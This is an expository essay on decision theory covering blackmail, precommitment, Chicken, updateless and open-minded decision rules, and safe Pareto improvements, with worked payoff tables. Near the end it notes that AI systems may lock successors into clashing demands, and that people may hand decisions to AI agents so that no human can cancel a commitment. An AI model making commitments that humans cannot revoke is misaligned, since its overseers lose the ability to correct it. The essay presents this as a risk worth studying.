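Once the threat has arrived, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $10,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying. The two-step rule recommends refusing if the blackmailer's forecasts are more than about 91% accurate. If they are less accurate, it recommends paying, so the rule does not imply that one should never give in to blackmail.

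The case for refusing also depends on this blackmailer adapting to his victims. If he threatened everybody, a policy of paying would cost $1,000 and a policy of refusing would cost $10,000. He might even prefer to threaten everybody, because if his victims adapt to him, a reputation for threatening people regardless of their character will make them pay. Each side does best if its own policy is fixed and the other side adapts to it, as in Chicken.

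In a stranger case from Yudkowsky and Soares, there is reason to refuse a demand for money even though it carries no real threat. An honest and perfect predictor writes to a homeowner asking for $1,000. He explains that he sends this letter only if either the house has termites and the owner won't pay, or it has no termites and the owner will. An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the damage costs $1,000,000. Owners who would pay lose an average of $10,000 to termites and another $990 to the predictor, while owners who would refuse lose only the $10,000. Owners who would refuse get a letter only if their house has termites, but refusing doesn't make termites more likely.

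A CDT agent also refuses to pay here, since paying can't remove termites. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is quite sympathetic to EDT, finds this the most troubling case for it. He thinks it matters that a habit of paying brings more letters.

### Does the first to commit still win?

In an old LessWrong discussion about a blackmailer called Baron Chastity, one participant defends the slogan that whoever precommits first wins. He argues that if you learn of the Baron's commitment before you have made your own, it will seem rational to make an exception and give in. He doesn't think an earlier date in itself gives a commitment any special power.

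Another participant replies, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that you can act as if you had already bound yourself. The Baron can read your code, see that you reason this way, and conclude that threatening you is pointless. This participant calls the approach "free precommitment". The two disagree less than they thought, because the first participant regards anyone who refuses to make exceptions as having been committed all along. A third argues that if all rational choice consists of such implicit commitments, the word "precommitment" is redundant.

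If an agent can act on a commitment without having made it, it can't matter who committed first. But the reply gives this ability only to the victim. The Baron can also wish he had bound himself to carry out his threats before he read anyone's code, and he can also act as if he had. The slogan then fails for a worse reason than its critic had in mind, because neither side wins. In Chicken, for example, two drivers who both act as if they had committed to going straight will crash.

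Free precommitments are also hard to prove. In a related exchange, a commenter notes that an agent gains by making others believe it has an unbending policy, whether or not it does, so they have no reason to take its word. The reply is that an agent shouldn't commit itself if it knows nobody will believe it. That is sensible advice for someone considering a threat, but it means the agent again needs evidence that others can inspect, such as a steering wheel lying in the road.

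### Which earlier self?

Carlsmith phrases the retrospective rule as a question: what would you have wanted yourself to commit to? He finds the rule appealing and would happily pay a driver who had rescued him from the desert. But he finds it extremely unclear what the rule implies, because the answer depends on who is asked.

An adult could consult the child they once were, but that child may have believed in a religion the adult now rejects, and probably knew little about anything. A soul imagined before birth would have no particular beliefs, and Carlsmith wonders whether it would even know basic logic. The adult could instead imagine a superintelligent version of their childhood self, but it would have to forget some things, such as what is in the boxes. Carlsmith doubts there is a principled way to decide what it should forget.

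Chicken shows how easily the choice of earlier self can reverse the advice. Suppose the other driver is either calculating, in which case he perfectly foresees the player's policy and picks his best reply, or reckless, in which case he always goes straight. The player has to decide what to do on seeing the other car coming straight on. If the player's policy is to go straight anyway, a calculating driver will swerve, so the policy costs 10 times the probability of a reckless driver. If the policy is to swerve, both types will go straight, so it always costs 1. Going straight is therefore the better policy if that probability is below 10%. Here are three vantage points the same player might use:

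| Vantage point | Chance that the other driver is reckless | Value of going straight | Value of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a child | 1% | −0.1 | −1 |
| Last year, after reading accident reports | 20% | −2 | −1 |
| This morning, after hearing that the other driver is careful | 5% | −0.5 | −1 |

The player should have committed as a child to going straight, last year to swerving, and this morning to going straight. The rule doesn't specify which of these commitments to honour, and a player who wants to win has a motive to pick the one that sounds toughest.

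Greene's answer was to judge from the beginning of everything. That might give two rivals the same starting beliefs, but his agents keep their present utilities, so each driver would still want the other to give way. They could agree only if they also ignored which driver they were. Both could then accept a rule such as "the car coming from the north swerves", which gives an average loss of 0.5 and never leads to a crash. This is close to Rawls's original position, to which Woodford compared his central bank's imaginary commitment. But a driver who ignores which car is his gives up an advantage that his rival may keep.

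Even an agent that judges its commitments from a fixed point in time may not find a usable policy. Carlsmith asks whether the hitchhiker should pay, or should instead have resolved never to accept a lift, to discourage a younger self from taking foolish trips into the desert. Once an agent will accept a guaranteed loss for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen, it can no longer dismiss a strange policy just because it involves a loss. Carlsmith's mocking example is a commitment to carve statues of square circles and burn oneself at the stake for the average of all logically impossible gods.

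### What an updateless driver can afford to learn

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that becoming updateless would not free even superintelligent agents from this trap. If one driver lets her action depend on what the other driver does, she will never crash, but he can exploit this by going straight. She can prevent this by ignoring what he does, but then she may crash. Even thinking about what he will probably do can have the same effect as seeing it, if her conclusion would make her give way and he can predict this. Demski has described two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the most uninformed decision.

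In the comments, Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. He and Soares argued similarly about looking into the transparent boxes. Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, and says that his talk of being "scared" was partly a caricature. But these agents must use their prior beliefs to decide in advance which facts should affect their actions, so agents with different priors can adopt policies that clash.

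Yudkowsky seems right about a single agent. A driver with a good policy loses nothing by watching the other car. But watching doesn't prevent a crash if each driver has concluded from their own prior that the good policy is to go straight whatever they see.

Soto also questions the hope that very intelligent agents will find some way to coordinate. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself. He thinks bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because greater intelligence helps agents find fair agreements but also ways to get a little more than their share. Such agents may still coordinate, but we can't infer that they will from their intelligence alone.

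One reader suggests that agents should ignore what they observe when choosing a policy but take account of everything they work out by reasoning. Such an agent would pay Omega when the bet depended on a coin toss, but not when it depended on a digit of π that the agent had calculated. The reader argues that thinking clearly would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standard, so agents would stop racing to commit before thinking. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation, and he doesn't expect every rival to respect one. In Chicken, a driver who works out that the other is committed to going straight would swerve and lose 1, and a rival who foresaw this would have a reason to commit himself. The reader accepts some losses of this kind for the sake of a simpler theory.

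### Changing a commitment without simply updating

Macé and colleagues start from the fact that an agent may overlook a possibility entirely. Suppose a driver, Alice, has never considered that anyone might be reckless. She assumes that every opponent will foresee her policy and respond to it, so she commits to going straight and expects to lose nothing. Then she sees the other car coming straight at her, and it occurs to her that some drivers go straight no matter what.

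If Alice is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to reckless drivers had she thought of them at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If she settles on 50%, going straight has an expected value of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

This differs from ordinary updating because Alice doesn't treat the oncoming car as evidence about its driver. If her revised probability is only 5%, going straight is worth −0.5 and is still the better policy. She therefore drives on, even though the other driver must be reckless, since a calculating one would have foreseen her choice and swerved. Like the agent who takes the box with the bomb in it, she follows a good policy even in the one situation where it is sure to fail.

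A calculating driver who knows that Alice is open-minded can exploit her. He goes straight in order to make her think of reckless drivers, and if she then gives them a high enough prior probability, she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They also define an "unexploitable" version, on which Alice revises her plan only if doing so wouldn't let a rival take advantage of her. Here is how each version does in their game:

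| Alice's approach | Against a calculating driver | Against a reckless driver |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded, revised probability above 10% | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, revised probability below 10% | 0 | −10 |
| Unexploitable | 0 | −10 |
| CDT | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded version that follows the revised prior, even though a rival can sometimes exploit it. In this game, however, it can only give the closed-minded driver's results or those of CDT, depending on the revised probability. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle for agents who think of a new possibility, keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. But it doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and whether Alice swerves depends on that.

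A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. The reply is that an open-minded agent loses nothing when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. Each claim is correct under the prior it uses. Being willing to swerve lowers Alice's expected result from 0 to −1 under her original prior, but raises it from −5 to −1 under her revised one.

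Open-mindedness could also help the two drivers at the start of this section, who each put the chance of meeting a committed opponent at 3%. If each later realises that the other probably reasoned the same way, both may decide that the figure should have been well above the 5.3% threshold. They would then go back to responding and lose 0.5 each instead of 10. But a driver who expects his rival to relent would do better to stay closed-minded, since he would lose nothing. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might want to close its mind, for example because others find a fixed policy easier to simulate. Agents could then race again, this time to close their minds first.

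Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a case that involves no rivals. Omega carries out its counterfactual mugging, then returns a week later with the same request, based on the same coin toss. The agent has known since the first week that the coin landed tails, but its prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so paying looks as good as it did the first time. If Omega came back every week for a year, the agent would hand over $5,200.

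Nothing in this story makes the agent think of a new possibility. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, someone who co-wrote the original proposal says that an agent may also revise its prior by reflecting on how priors should be set. That could let the weary payer stop. It also makes the theory much less definite, because an agent that dislikes what a commitment requires can usually find a reason to think its prior should have been different.

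### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is to accept that rivals will sometimes make incompatible commitments and to limit the damage. One LessWrong contributor suggests resisting an unfair demand just enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose Alice thinks it fair for both drivers to swerve and each lose 0.5, but she learns that her opponent has committed to going straight. If she goes straight 6% of the time and otherwise swerves, his expected payoff is −0.6, which is worse than the −0.5 he would have received under her terms. Her expected payoff is −1.54, compared with −1 if she always swerved.

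The same method works for the parties dividing $100. If the first party demands $66.67 and the second accepts only 74% of the time, the first can expect $49.33, less than the $50 it could have had without a dispute. Negotiations then fail about a quarter of the time, whereas they would fail every time if both parties made absolute commitments. But the method deters only rivals who can foresee it, so Alice just takes an extra risk if she uses it against a reckless driver.

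A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that a superintelligence (ASI) could escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that its method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

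*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example of such an overlap. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that people may create such situations on purpose. A commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent.

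The agenda's proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have played without it. For example, the drivers could fit automatic brakes that turn a crash, with a payoff of -10 for each driver, into a sudden stop with a payoff of -2 for each. If they drive as they would have without them, neither is worse off, and each is better off by 8 whenever they would have crashed.

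But brakes also make it safer to be aggressive. With the numbers from the start of this section, committing to go straight was worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a committed opponent was below 5.3%. With brakes, that threshold rises to 33%. The improvement is therefore safe only if each driver also commits to choosing as if the brakes weren't there, and the other can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that can be verified after the fact. For the drivers, this might mean inspecting each other's reasoning once the brakes have stopped the cars.
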